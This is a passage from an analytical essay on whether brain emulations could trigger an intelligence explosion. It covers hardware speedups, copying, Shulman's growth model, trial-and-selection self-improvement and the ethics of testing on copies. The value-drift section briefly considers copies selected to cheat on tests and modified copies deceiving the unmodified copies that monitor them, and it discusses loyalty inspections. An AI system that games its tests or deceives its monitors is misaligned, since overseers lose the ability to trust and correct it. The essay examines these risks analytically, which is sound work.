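Hanson agreed in his commentary on Chalmers, *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), that civilisation should have vastly greater mental capacities within centuries, surely in total and probably in individual creatures and devices too. He thought anyone could reach this conclusion by extending historical trends, without Chalmers's analysis.

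Chalmers answered that the trends are too slow. The trends Hanson cited included the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores of about three points a decade. Over 300 years that would add 90 points, which might be enough for AI+ but would be far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse. Chalmers granted that economic and cultural development might be more powerful, but he saw little reason to expect them to produce such a large change within centuries either.

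Chalmers's and Hanson's forecasts for emulations are close in calendar time. Chalmers expects AI+ within decades of human-level AI. Hanson expects the age of em to last a year or two, and it could end because somebody has built human-level AI or learned how to redesign minds. They differ over how much thinking has to happen first. A thousand emulated neuroscientists, each running a thousand times faster than a person, would do two million years of work in two calendar years. Chalmers expects this much work to produce an extendible method, but for Hanson to be right, most of it must yield little more than tweaks.

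Some features of Hanson's economy would slow the research down. Like Hall, he thinks large families of copies might be at a disadvantage in creative work. Computers would also seem slow to a fast emulation. Running an experiment on a copied brain at the emulation's own speed would take about as much hardware as running the emulation itself, and its employer could use that hardware to run another worker who earns money. Hanson also argues that the economy would grow more by adding workers and machines than through new ideas, although he thinks innovation would still matter greatly.

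The same economy would also reward the research well. A company that found a way to make an emulation slightly cleverer could apply it to millions of copies at once, whereas a surgeon would have to operate on each patient separately. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a one per cent advantage could decide which emulations employers copied. If a few million years of work would be enough to understand the brain, somebody in Hanson's world would have a strong reason to pay for that work.

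## The view that faster hardware, more copies and better access to information are enough

Even if centuries of study produced nothing better than Hanson's tweaks, emulations could still move to better computers, make more copies of themselves and read whatever people have written. None of this requires design-level understanding. Some writers think these advantages would be enough to start an intelligence explosion, so they reject premise 5 and don't need to dispute the other four.

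### Faster chips for an unchanged mind

Loosemore and Goertzel considered the objection that a mind's software might be too complicated for the mind to improve. They answered that the mind could "always leave the software alone and develop faster hardware". They thought a significant intelligence explosion would be possible if the new hardware ran a thousand times faster. They had in mind a machine that understood its own design, but their answer doesn't depend on that understanding, so it also applies to an emulation.

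An engineer can speed up a chip without understanding the emulated brain that runs on it, because the chip only does the arithmetic that updates each cell. The engineer needs to know which operations are most common, how much memory they use and how far the data has to travel, but not whether a particular neuron helps to recognise faces or do sums.

An emulated chip designer can also check her work easily. If the new chip does arithmetic by exactly the same rules as the old one, the same emulation with the same inputs should produce the same numbers, only sooner. Any mismatch reveals a fault, so she doesn't have to measure intelligence. She could do this job with the knowledge of electronics she had before her scan.

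Loosemore and Goertzel based their thousandfold figure on the slowness of neurons, which send signals along fluid-filled fibres by opening and closing molecular gates and exchange information about once a millisecond. They called a thousandfold gain from switching to silicon and copper "a conservative estimate". The speed of light limits how fast an electronic brain could run, but they thought it would be a strange coincidence if evolution, with its slow materials, had already brought the brain close to that limit.

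Their reasoning suits a machine with an electronic part for each neuron better than software on an ordinary computer. Software has to calculate what each neuron does, which may take thousands of operations per millisecond of brain time, so its speed depends on how much computing power its owner can afford. Communication may also be a bigger problem than they expected. At a thousand times human speed, a millisecond of brain time lasts a microsecond, and a message between two machines in a modern supercomputer typically takes at least that long. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory capacity and the links between processors, not raw processing power, are now the main hardware limits on simulations the size of a mammal's brain. A thousandfold speedup may be possible, but it would probably require purpose-built machines.

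### The speed explosion with factories included

In the speed explosion that Chalmers described, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before, so all of them together take

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

After n doublings, 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed.

The sum leaves out manufacturing time. Hutter points out that machines in the physical world would still have to make the new computers, and Sotala mentions building time as a bottleneck that could end the process. Suppose that each generation takes six months to make, however fast its designers think. That assumption is generous, since an advanced chip now spends around three months in the factory and a new factory takes years to build. The total after n generations becomes 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) + n/2 years, which grows without limit.

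| Doublings | Speed compared with the start | Years, counting thought only | Years, with six months of manufacturing per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8 times | 3.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | just under 4 | 9 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | just under 4 | 14 |

After the first few generations, the factories limit the pace, and speed doubles about every six months. That would still be very fast progress, but there would no longer be a date by which all of it had happened. Loosemore and Goertzel's argument does not depend on such a date, since they said that even a century-long climb to a thousand times the human level would be an explosion of sorts.

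Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, arrived at a similar infinity by adding researchers instead of speeding them up. He imagined buying machines that could do the work of computer scientists. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, starting at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the rate of spending. Then

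dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

Spending buys machine researchers, and each dollar buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. More researchers in turn make the price of computing fall faster. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone would halve that price every four years. If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community (R = 0.1), c becomes infinite after about 11 years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes a little over 21 years.

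Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and expected only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He had assumed that twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast, and that cheaper computers are available as soon as somebody designs them. Any fixed delay in delivery would remove this infinity as well.

Manufacturing is only one of the jobs that faster thought would not shorten. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate the effect of such jobs. Sotala cites it for programs that run on many processors, but it applies to any task. If a fraction f of the work becomes n times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

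1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

If thought takes 90% of the time in a chip project and waiting for tests and factories takes 10%, designers who think 1,000 times faster would speed the project up by 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9 times. Infinitely fast designers would only raise that to 10. If thought took 99% of the time, the same 1,000-fold increase would speed the project up about 91 times.

Loosemore and Goertzel expected the waiting to shrink too, because an ingenious experimenter might replace one slow test with several small, quick ones. They noted that companies complain about the cost and scarcity of researchers, not about slow experiments, and they doubted that science had reached the limits of talent and of experimental speed at the same time. They are probably right that experiments could go faster. But companies complain about researchers while researchers are expensive, and they might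 well complain about slow experiments once thinking became cheap. Halving the waiting in the first example would make the project about 20 times faster. To make it a thousand times faster, the designers would have to cut the waiting a thousandfold as well.

### What copies add

A human worker takes two or three decades to raise and educate, but an emulation can be copied for the cost of the hardware to run the copy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from 2008 in which Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how suddenly machine intelligence might take off. In a guest post, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that an investor would pay for one copy of a programmer to learn a new programming language at high speed and then duplicate that copy, rather than teach a million copies separately. He expected successive waves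 of better-trained copies to displace their predecessors.

Sotala describes another of Shulman's ideas, which is to save a copy of a worker when she is rested and keen, and to replace the running copy with the saved one whenever it tires. She would then spend all her working hours in her best state, so her average output would rise without any change to how her brain works. However, each replacement would not know what its predecessor had just learned unless the predecessor had left a note.

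Each of a thousand copies of a person has only that person's abilities. Hutter argues that if extra computing power goes only into adding individuals, each one's intelligence stays bounded. A society may be more intelligent than any of its members, as an ant colony seems to be, but he sees no clear link between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and how intelligent that decision is.

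How much copies achieve together depends on how well they communicate. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff wrote that two scientists who work more or less independently do about twice the work of one, and that two who communicate very well do far more. He expected one large machine, whose parts could share everything in detail, to do better still. Emulated copies would have to talk and write to one another, as people do, but they might cooperate unusually well. Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such loyalty would help most with work that a team can divide and least with problems that require one person to keep many ideas in mind at once.

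### Shulman's model of cheaper emulation

In another of the 2008 posts, Shulman argued that copying and research would reinforce each other. He let s stand for the research already done on emulation software, in researcher-years, h for the hardware a project owns, and e for the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project then runs h·e researchers, each of whom adds one researcher-year every year, so

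ds/dt = h·e(s).

Research reduces the hardware each emulation needs, so the same hardware can run more researchers. The outcome depends on how quickly e, the number of emulations a unit of hardware can run, rises with s, the total research done so far. Nobody knows how quickly it rises. Suppose e is proportional to s, so that doubling the total research halves the hardware needed per emulation. A project that has done 10,000 researcher-years of work and has the hardware for 1,000 emulated researchers then adds to s at 10% a year. Because the number of researchers grows in proportion to s, the rate stays at 10%, and both double every (ln 2)/0.1 years, or about 7 years. If a government gave the project 100 times as much hardware, the growth rate would rise to 1,000% a year and the doubling time would fall to about 25 days.

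If returns diminish so that e is proportional to the square root of s, the project has to quadruple its research to halve the hardware each emulation needs. On the original hardware, the number of researchers takes 20 years to double and another 40 to double again. With 100 times the hardware, those periods shrink to 73 days and 146 days. After a year, this larger project could run six times as many researchers as it started with, compared with about 22,000 times as many if e were proportional to s.

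Shulman recognised that steady doubling requires a very specific relationship between e and s, and that self-improvement would "slow to a crawl" if the relationship were weaker. He relied on a sudden increase in hardware to produce the explosion. In both examples, extra hardware shortens every interval by the same factor, but the intervals still lengthen when returns diminish.

The model can produce explosive growth without any researcher becoming cleverer. When e doubles, the project can run twice as many researchers for the same money, each as able as before. Shulman expected the researchers to find ways of improving their abilities too, but the equation covers only cheaper emulation.

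The value of e can also rise only so far. Hanson expected the first working emulation to be far more detailed than necessary. Its makers would try many shortcuts, check each time that the emulated person stayed sane, and quickly cut the cost by several factors of ten before further savings became hard to find. Yudkowsky doubted that they could save so much without understanding the software well enough to write an AI of their own. He wrote that claiming to make an emulated bird vastly more efficient without knowing how it works was a much stronger claim than claiming to emulate a whole bird. He added that anyone who could make uploads a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane could also upgrade them.

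Hanson's savings seem possible even if developers understand only the brain's components. If a simpler model of a synapse gives the same responses as a complicated one, developers can use it throughout the brain without knowing what the brain does with it. But once every component is as simple as it can be, further savings would require replacing whole circuits with shorter programs that do the same job, and developers would have to know what that job was. At that point Yudkowsky's objection applies, and e stops rising unless somebody has learned how the brain works.

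### Hanson's economic objections

Hanson thought that Shulman had made a basic economic mistake. A project that sets its emulations to work on research gives up the money it could earn by renting them out. Because of this opportunity cost, the project's own researchers are not really cheap. Making emulations profitably would bring in wealth, but wealthy rivals could pay for research too.

Yudkowsky replied that the leading project would get its emulated researchers "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage would compound. Hanson answered that if buying from oneself were so valuable, companies would form large groups and supply one another at cost, but conglomerates usually become more efficient when broken up. The economist James Miller added that a rival with a costlier emulation but good prospects could borrow all the money it needed.

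Shulman replied that rivals could not buy what the leader had. While only one project knew how to make an emulation cheaper than a skilled employee, it would get far more research per dollar than anyone else. Selling the technology early would give the secret away, so even a company that cared only about profit had a reason to wait and keep improving it. Miller's rival could borrow only if lenders trusted the courts to enforce repayment and expected no government to seize the technology.

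They also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson expected information to leak, and found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. Shulman pointed out that companies often keep technical secrets for months and that armies have kept some for much longer. How much a year's lead matters depends on how e rises with s. With the larger stock of hardware, a year's lead is worth a factor of 22,000 if e is proportional to s, but a factor of six if e grows with the square root of s.

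Most of this exchange concerns whether one project could leave the others behind, and an intelligence explosion doesn't require that. Hanson agreed that fast emulations would speed up the whole economy. Leaks might even help research as a whole, because every project could build on the others' results. His point about opportunity cost is more relevant here, because opportunity costs would slow research in every project.

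### Information and tools from outside the mind

An emulation could also have very quick access to libraries, databases and other programs. (Access to its own internal state is a separate matter, because that might help it to understand itself.) A person who reads 250 words a minute finishes a 100,000-word book in six hours and forty minutes. An emulation of that person running a thousand times faster would finish it in 24 seconds, but the reading would still feel like six hours and forty minutes to her, and she would remember no more of the book than if she had read it on paper.

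Sotala suggests that digital minds with more processing power and better mechanisms for handling concepts might learn to read faster, even in subjective time. For an emulation, that would mean changing how its brain processes language, which would be an improvement in design. Hutter considered a mind with instant access to all information, which he thought was similar to what the internet already offers, only faster. He expected such a mind to make better decisions, but only up to a point, because limited computing power would restrict how much information it could search and use.

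Other software would help an emulation in much the way it helps people. The emulated person could use a calculator or question an AI system through a simulated screen and keyboard. Even though she runs on a computer, connecting her neurons directly to the calculator would require somebody to know which neurons should receive the answer, and in what form. Running faster would also make her waits for other software feel longer. At a thousand times human speed, she would wait nearly 17 hours of her own time for a calculation that keeps a human waiting for a minute.

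Sotala also imagines that a digital mind that masters a skill could pass it to the others, but only "to the extent that skills can be modularized". An emulated team could share a surgeon's skill on the first day by copying the surgeon, with all her memories and habits. To move only the skill into another emulated brain, researchers would have to find the connections that store it and separate the skill from everything else those connections do.

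Hanson used the engineer Douglas Engelbart's work to test how much people gain from better tools. In 1962 Engelbart proposed computer tools that would help people make better computer tools, and by 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools did not make the team dramatically more productive, even at improving its tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky objected to treating Engelbart's mouse as comparable to a bigger prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning and reasoning, but the comparison is fair if nobody knows how to improve an emulation's cortex.

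### How much computing one emulation would need

In their roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run one human emulation in real time, which depends on how much detail matters. For a model that tracks electrical activity along each cell, they assumed 10¹⁵ small compartments, a thousand operations per compartment at each step and ten thousand steps a second, for a total of 10²² operations per second. Sotala reports that they thought the true requirement most likely lay between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵.

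Some well-known figures are much lower. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain's own computation at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, but warns that a computer of that power would not necessarily reproduce a human mind. An emulation would probably need more, because it has to calculate physical events that simply happen in a living neuron.

El Capitan, the American supercomputer ranked first in the world in 2025, performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ high-precision operations per second, just enough for the lowest estimate. The largest AI data centres of 2026 contain hundreds of thousands of chips, each capable of a few times 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so a whole centre can reach roughly 10²¹. If an emulation could use all of a centre's capacity, its speed would be as follows.

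| Detail in the model | Operations per second in real time | Speed on a 10²¹ machine |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons as simple units that fire | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 times human speed |
| Electrical activity within each cell | 10²² | one tenth of human speed |
| Chemistry within each cell | 10²⁵ | one ten-thousandth of human speed |

In the last row, a second of thought takes nearly three hours and a day of thought takes 27 years. The limits on memory and communication would make real speeds lower in every row.

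A costly first emulation would therefore start slowly. In the 2008 debate, Miller imagined a group renting billions of dollars' worth of hardware for a thousand hours just to prove that emulation worked. The emulation might need ten seconds to do one second's thinking. Nobody would use it to design chips, so human engineers would have to bring the cost down first. Shulman's feedback would begin only once an emulated researcher was cheaper than a human one. Loosemore and Goertzel accept that if the first human-level machine needed a supercomputer, its owners could build perhaps hundreds more in a couple of years, but probably not a million. They think this would slow only the early stages.

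The type of hardware also affects how suddenly a project could expand. In a later LessWrong discussion, *[SEQ RERUN] Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, one participant expected emulations to run on computing power that a project could rent by the second. Another replied that cutting-edge computation often requires custom hardware. A project that could rent hardware might increase its capacity a hundredfold overnight, while one that depended on custom chips would have to wait for them to be manufactured.

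If brain scanning takes much longer to develop than computers do, the start could be fast instead. By the time anybody had a working emulation, there might be enough cheap computing to run it quickly and in thousands of copies. Sotala calls this a hardware overhang. At present, scanning seems more likely to come later, since scanning a whole human brain in the necessary detail is still a distant prospect.

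### Whether these gains improve the design

All the gains in this section are speed gains. Whether they could amount to an intelligence explosion depends partly on what the term means. Loosemore and Goertzel define it by the pace of discovery, and would use the term if a thousand years of science and technology arrived in one year. Premise 5 could well be false by that standard, provided that experiments and factories kept up. Yudkowsky held that emulations are "just people in silicon instead of carbon" and that the future Hanson described was "more of the same but faster", not an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

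The disagreement is partly about what kind of problem designing a better mind is. Fast copies will solve it sooner if it only takes more hours of competent work, as chip design usually does, but no number of copies will help if it takes an idea that no human mind could form. Nobody knows which is the case.

Shulman argued for the first by asking Hanson to imagine that he could spend a hundred years studying AI in eight hours, then split into a million copies that each ran a thousand times faster than a person and had emulated brains to experiment on. Would he really be unable to build a superhuman AI within a month? The copies would do more than 80 million years of work in that month. The eight hours of study would be harder to arrange, because Hanson would have to run at about 110,000 times human speed. Even at the roadmap's lowest estimate, that requires 10²³ operations per second, about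 a hundred times what the largest data centres can do. But if Shulman is right that so much work would produce a superhuman AI, premise 5 fails even on Yudkowsky's definition, because speed gains would make possible the research that led to a better design.

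## The view that an emulation could improve itself by trial and selection

Shulman's million fast researchers might be able to improve their minds without first discovering how to build a better one, by experimenting on copies of themselves. An experimenter can change a copy, see whether it thinks better, and keep the change if it does, without learning why it worked. If this succeeds, premise 4 is false, because an emulation could improve its design without design-level understanding.

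### The procedure

Shulman described such a procedure in his 2010 paper, and Sotala adopted it. It amounts to what AI researchers call evolutionary search:

1. Save the emulation in a healthy, rested state.
2. Make thousands or millions of copies and alter each one differently.
3. Give every copy the same tests.
4. Keep the best copy as the template for the next generation and delete the rest, which frees their hardware.
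5. Repeat with the new template.

Shulman first applied trial and selection to teaching. Copies with identical brains would receive different lessons, and the best student would become the template. He then proposed altering the emulation software in the same way.

These experiments would need fewer subjects than a drug trial to detect a small benefit, because copies all start out the same, while volunteers differ in age, genes and history. Hanson recognized this advantage in his 1994 essay, though he was writing about changing what uploads want. He warned that somebody might combine crude methods, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, with the ability to rerun an experiment from an identical starting point.

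A change that helps one brain may not help another. Shulman expected some improvements to depend on peculiarities of the person they were tested on, and others to work in unrelated emulations too.

### What experimenters could change

The crudest method is to strengthen some connections and weaken others at random, which requires no knowledge of the brain. But with a hundred trillion connections, altering a few would probably have no noticeable effect, and altering a great many would mostly add noise.

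Shulman and Sotala suggest imitating drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes instead. Understanding the individual components is enough to imitate many drugs. If a drug makes one type of receptor more responsive, the experimenter raises one number wherever that receptor occurs. She can also confine the change to a single brain region, which a pill cannot do. To imitate surgery, she disconnects a region and restores the saved copy if the result is bad.

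Gene variants are harder to imitate, because many of them act while the brain is growing and the emulation is a copy of an adult brain. Hanson expected that early upload technology would not be able to model how a child's brain develops. Experimenters would have to imitate the end result of a variant, such as extra branches on certain neurons, and guess what the new branches should connect to.

Sotala also mentions editing out the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. An emulation that never tired would get more done, but this is closer to a gain in speed than in ability, since the emulation might have solved the same problems with more rest.

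Entirely new mental abilities would be a more ambitious goal. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", a brain region that would let someone perceive computer code as directly as the visual cortex lets people perceive objects. Someone with a codic cortex might see at a glance that two differently written programs do the same thing, much as people see a blue object as blue in yellow or red light. Trial and selection could produce such a region only if the half-finished versions were useful, because otherwise the experimenters would have no reason to keep them.

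### How much one round could gain

Suppose experimenters measure ability on a scale like that of an IQ test, where 15 points is one standard deviation among people. Suppose also that their changes shift ability by an average of −5 points, with a standard deviation of 3, and that the shifts follow a bell curve. With these illustrative numbers, only about 48 in 1,000 altered copies would be better than the original.

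The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the experimenters have a perfect test, they find that copy and gain

−5 + 3 × 3.24 = 4.7 points.

Real tests measure ability imperfectly. If r is the correlation between test scores and true ability, the expected gain falls to −5 + r × 3 × 3.24. At r = 0.5 the expected gain is −0.1, so the chosen copy is on average no better than the original.

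The experimenters could easily fail to notice that they had gained nothing. If random error causes the low correlation, the winning copy's score will be about 14 points above the original's true ability, because picking the highest score also picks the luckiest copy. They would have to test the winner again, alongside an unmodified copy, to find out.

| Copies tested | Average gain with a perfect test | Average gain when r = 0.5 |
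|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.4 | −2.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | −1.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.6 | 2.3 |

Better testing improves the result with much less computation than making more copies. If the experimenters give each of 1,000 copies four independent tests instead of one, the correlation rises from 0.5 to about 0.76 and the gain to 2.4 points, the same gain as from testing a million copies once each. However, averaging removes only random error, so repeating the tests will not help if they measure skill at short puzzles and the experimenters want original research.

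Ten rounds at 4.7 points each would add 47 points, more than three standard deviations. But the experimenters would probably find the easiest improvements first. If the average change became one point worse with each round, the gains would be 4.7, 3.7, 2.7, 1.7 and 0.7 points, and the process would stop after a total gain of about 14 points. Cleverer copies, however, might choose better changes to try. If that made the average change one point better with each round, the gains would grow, which would be recursive self-improvement. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

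The bell curve may also overestimate the gains. If no available change can add more than one point, a single round cannot gain more than that, however many copies the experimenters test.

### Why testing would be slow

An experimenter can tell within minutes that a copy has lost the ability to speak. Small differences in general ability take much longer to detect, because they show mainly in long, difficult work. Two mathematicians with the same examination marks may differ greatly in what they prove over the next ten years. Sotala notes that some modifications could also cause problems that appear only later, and so proposes intensive tests over an extended period.

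If each test lasts a year of the copy's own time, a copy running at a thousand times human speed finishes in less than nine hours, but the test takes as much computation as it would at human speed. One round with 1,000 copies requires 1,000 years of emulated thought. One of the largest data centres of 2026 could finish the round in a year, by Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest estimate of the computing an emulation needs. If the emulation has to model electrical activity within each cell, the same data centre would take 10,000 years.

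Screening the copies in stages would reduce the computation needed. The experimenters could drop the badly damaged copies after an hour and the weaker ones after a week, and run only a few dozen for the full year. But they would miss any change that makes a copy worse at first and better once its brain has adapted.

Long tests also age the copies. Hanson estimates that a mind has a few centuries before it grows inflexible, and a hundred rounds of year-long tests would use up one of them. Experimenters could avoid this by recording each successful change and applying it to the young, saved original, but they would lose whatever the winner had learned.

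Combining improvements from several winners would also be difficult. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson warned that there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different tasks. The experimenters could apply two successful changes to the same brain, but changes that help separately might interfere with each other, so they would have to test each combination.

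### Whether brains can survive blind changes

Hanson doubts that this kind of search would get far. He thinks the brain is so fragile that nearly every blind change would harm it, which is partly why *The Age of Em* allows only a few tweaks. He compares the brain to tangled object code, which random edits would also usually break. In 1994 he predicted that emulations with flaws in important details, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

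Shulman also expected most alterations to leave the copies cognitively impaired or mentally ill. But he thought it would be enough for a few alterations to help, because the experimenters could delete the other copies.

People who think Hanson exaggerates the brain's fragility point out that surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, usually in a child, and that many of these patients go on to walk, talk and attend school. Few programs would still run with half their code deleted. Electrical stimulation can also improve performance on some narrow tasks, so not every crude intervention does harm.

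Sceptics reply that evolution made brains robust only to problems that animals actually meet, such as injury, bleeding, ageing and a change of surroundings. A tenth of a milligram of LSD can disrupt a healthy adult's perception for hours without destroying any tissue. An experimenter might alter every synapse of one type at once, which no injury does. But animals have always had fevers and gone hungry, and both change the chemistry of the whole brain, so brains may also tolerate small brain-wide changes.

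The surgical cases make it less likely that most changes would be catastrophic, but they are weak evidence that any would be improvements. The patients recovered abilities but did not become cleverer than they would have been with two healthy hemispheres. A brain that compensates for harmful changes may also compensate for helpful ones. If compensation halves both the average loss and the spread in the earlier example, the gain from a perfect test also halves, to 2.4 points. Children also need months or years to recover from such an operation, which suggests that experimenters would have to wait a long time to see the effect of a large change.

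Human evolution is better evidence for this view, because blind variation and selection did produce a cleverer brain. But evolution altered genes, which guide the growth of the whole brain, so the parts could adjust to one another as they developed. Experimenters editing a finished adult brain would have to work without that growth. Each variant was also tested over a lifetime, and the whole process took millions of years.

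Premise 4 is therefore doubtful as a general rule. Trial and selection could probably find some improvements that nobody understood, which fits Hanson's limited set of tweaks. But an intelligence explosion would require continuing improvements, and neither the surgical cases nor the history of evolution shows that trial and selection would produce them on any practical timescale.

### Value drift

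The changes that make a copy score higher may also alter what it wants. This unintended change, called value drift, is a particular danger here because the experimenters would not know which connections hold a person's values. An edit intended to improve memory might also weaken compassion. Hanson thought it far from obvious that the values of a large mind can easily be separated from its other parts.

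Some of this drift would be random and would partly cancel out. If each edit moved a copy's concern for strangers by about one unit, up or down, 20 rounds of random changes would typically move it by √20, or about 4.5 units. But if that concern affects test scores, selection will push it in one direction. With a correlation of just −0.2 between the two, choosing the best of 1,000 copies reduces the concern by an average of 0.2 × 3.24, or about 0.65 units per round, which adds up to 13 units after 20 rounds. Such a correlation is easy to imagine, because a copy that cares only about its work will do more of it, and a copy willing to cheat may score higher still.

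If drift only slightly changes the weight a mind gives to the things it already cares about, the original person might still approve of most of what it does. Drift that removes a mind's compassion but leaves its desire for power is much more dangerous.

Shulman proposed to check the loyalty of copies through psychological testing, staged situations and direct inspection of their software. He said that regularly replacing working copies with fresh ones made from a saved state, his method for keeping them rested, would also stop experience from changing their values. This would work well for copies doing ordinary jobs, but it does not help with drift caused by the edits themselves, since going back to the state before an edit also discards the improvement.

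Hanson replied that finding and removing differences in values might take considerable resources. He added that evolution and culture have long shaped people to work in loyal teams, so increasing loyalty further might reduce something else, such as mental agility. Sotala mentions that a mind might try to prove formally that a change would leave its goals intact, but the proof would need an exact description of those goals, which nobody has for a human brain.

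The experimenters also couldn't rely on a modified copy to say whether its new values were good. In the LessWrong discussion *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in*, one participant remarked that people usually endorse changes in their values. Another thought this was mostly a tautology, because those people already hold the new values, and guessed that only about 10% of the effect reflected what their earlier selves would have approved. Sotala gives a more extreme example, in which an upload removes its grief by giving itself the delusion that its dead friends are alive. Afterwards, it may not want to correct the delusion. An unmodified copy would be a better judge, at least until the modified copies became clever enough to deceive it.

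One proposal for limiting drift is to select slowly, giving each improved generation a long time to study the procedure and make it safer before the next round. With luck, the copies would learn to improve themselves without much further drift while their values were still close to the original's. Alternatively, they could stop after a few rounds, when they were only a little cleverer than any human, and work on a safer way to build AI. If testing were slow, unmodified emulations running at the same speed would also have time to monitor it.

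The plan works only if the copies' ability to control drift grows faster than the drift, and if everyone with the technology is equally patient. Shulman did not expect such patience in an unregulated market. If an alteration made workers more productive but risked insanity or a change of values, competition could force its widespread adoption. He suggested that loyal groups of copies might enforce an agreement to prevent this. Each side would contribute copies to joint inspection teams and regularly restore them to a saved state so they could not carry away secrets. Hanson saw no particular reason to expect loyalty and coordination on such a scale. Governments could instead regulate the technology heavily or confine it to a single owner, who would then hold a great deal of power.

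The kind of people who volunteered might make this problem worse. Because the scan destroys the brain, the first emulations might come from people who are unusually willing to take risks. Anyone who then ran the selection procedure on herself would also have to be comfortable creating many damaged copies. Neither trait is a reason to expect her to take great care to preserve her values.

### The ethics of testing on copies

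In the worked example, about 950 of every 1,000 copies are worse than the original, and nearly 50 of those lose more than ten points. Twenty rounds would produce about 19,000 impaired minds. If each test lasted a year and nobody stopped any early, those minds would spend a combined 19,000 years impaired.

Whether this would be a moral catastrophe depends partly on whether emulations can suffer. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a principle of analogy for treating emulated animals. According to the bioethics news site BioEdge, the principle is that experimenters should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If the same rule covers people, deliberately damaging an emulated person is as bad as doing so to a living one. Experimenters could start with emulated monkeys or apes, but the rule would protect those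 too.

Sandberg does not claim to know that emulations would have experiences. On the blog where his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* appears, he argued that uncertain people should seek more information, hedge their bets and avoid actions they might regret. He also warned that researchers have a practical motive to decide that simulations don't matter, because this saves work and avoids conflict, and that changing their minds later would be painful.

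In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her thinking is incoherent, so the company adjusts her by trial and error, deleting many versions of her along the way. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mind resembles that of someone who is dreaming or psychotic, and after roughly another million she can think coherently. Bradley and Saad are mainly concerned with how the company then shapes Emma's goals, but their objections apply equally to selection for intelligence.

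Bradley and Saad argue that the company wrongs Emma by creating her for its own purposes while foreseeing the harm it will do her, by making her suffer, and by destroying so many versions of her. The company cannot claim self-defence, because the early versions were too confused to threaten anyone. Nor can it justify deleting them as kinder than leaving a damaged mind to live on, because it caused the damage. Giving the final version a happy life would not make up for what it did to the earlier ones, they argue, just as a thief who steals from you does not make up for it by giving a stranger a generous gift.

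Defenders of the procedure can appeal to consent. Hanson noted that copies could agree to the terms of their lives before being created. Shulman suggested choosing people who would accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death, or who do not regard the deletion of one copy among many as death. But the person who consents has an undamaged brain and does not know what the change will do. The altered copy may no longer agree, and may be too impaired for anyone to ask, whereas human volunteers in medical research can normally withdraw.

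Shulman draws on a disagreement among philosophers when he suggests that deletion need not be death. In a survey he cites, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies. If psychological similarity is what matters, deleting a copy made this morning may be no worse than forgetting a day.

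That reasoning is much less persuasive for test copies, because after a year with an altered brain, a copy has memories and perhaps a personality that exist nowhere else. Longer tests give more reliable results but make deleting each copy harder to justify.

Experimenters could store the failed copies instead of erasing them, since someone might eventually learn how to repair the damage. Storage should be cheap, because Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford a new archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time. Storing the copies would answer much of the objection to killing them, but it would not undo anything they had suffered before the experimenters switched them off.

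## Whether a brain could be copied before it is understood

Experiments on copies require a working emulation, and the argument against self-improvement depends on people being able to make one before anyone knows how a brain produces thought. Byrnes doubts that they can. The question is unsettled because no one has finished an emulation of any animal, but neuroscientists have mapped the complete nervous systems of a few small animals and built models from the maps. Those models give some idea of what people don't need to know about a brain to copy it.

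### Why a copy might not need a theory

Sandberg and Bostrom rest their case on *scale separation*, meaning that a system's large-scale behaviour does not depend on its fine detail. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up and dies away without following each atom. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep disturbing large ones, so a prediction has to include both. If the brain resembles the laser at some level between atoms and whole regions, modellers can copy everything at that level and ignore everything below it. If no such level exists, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation will not work.

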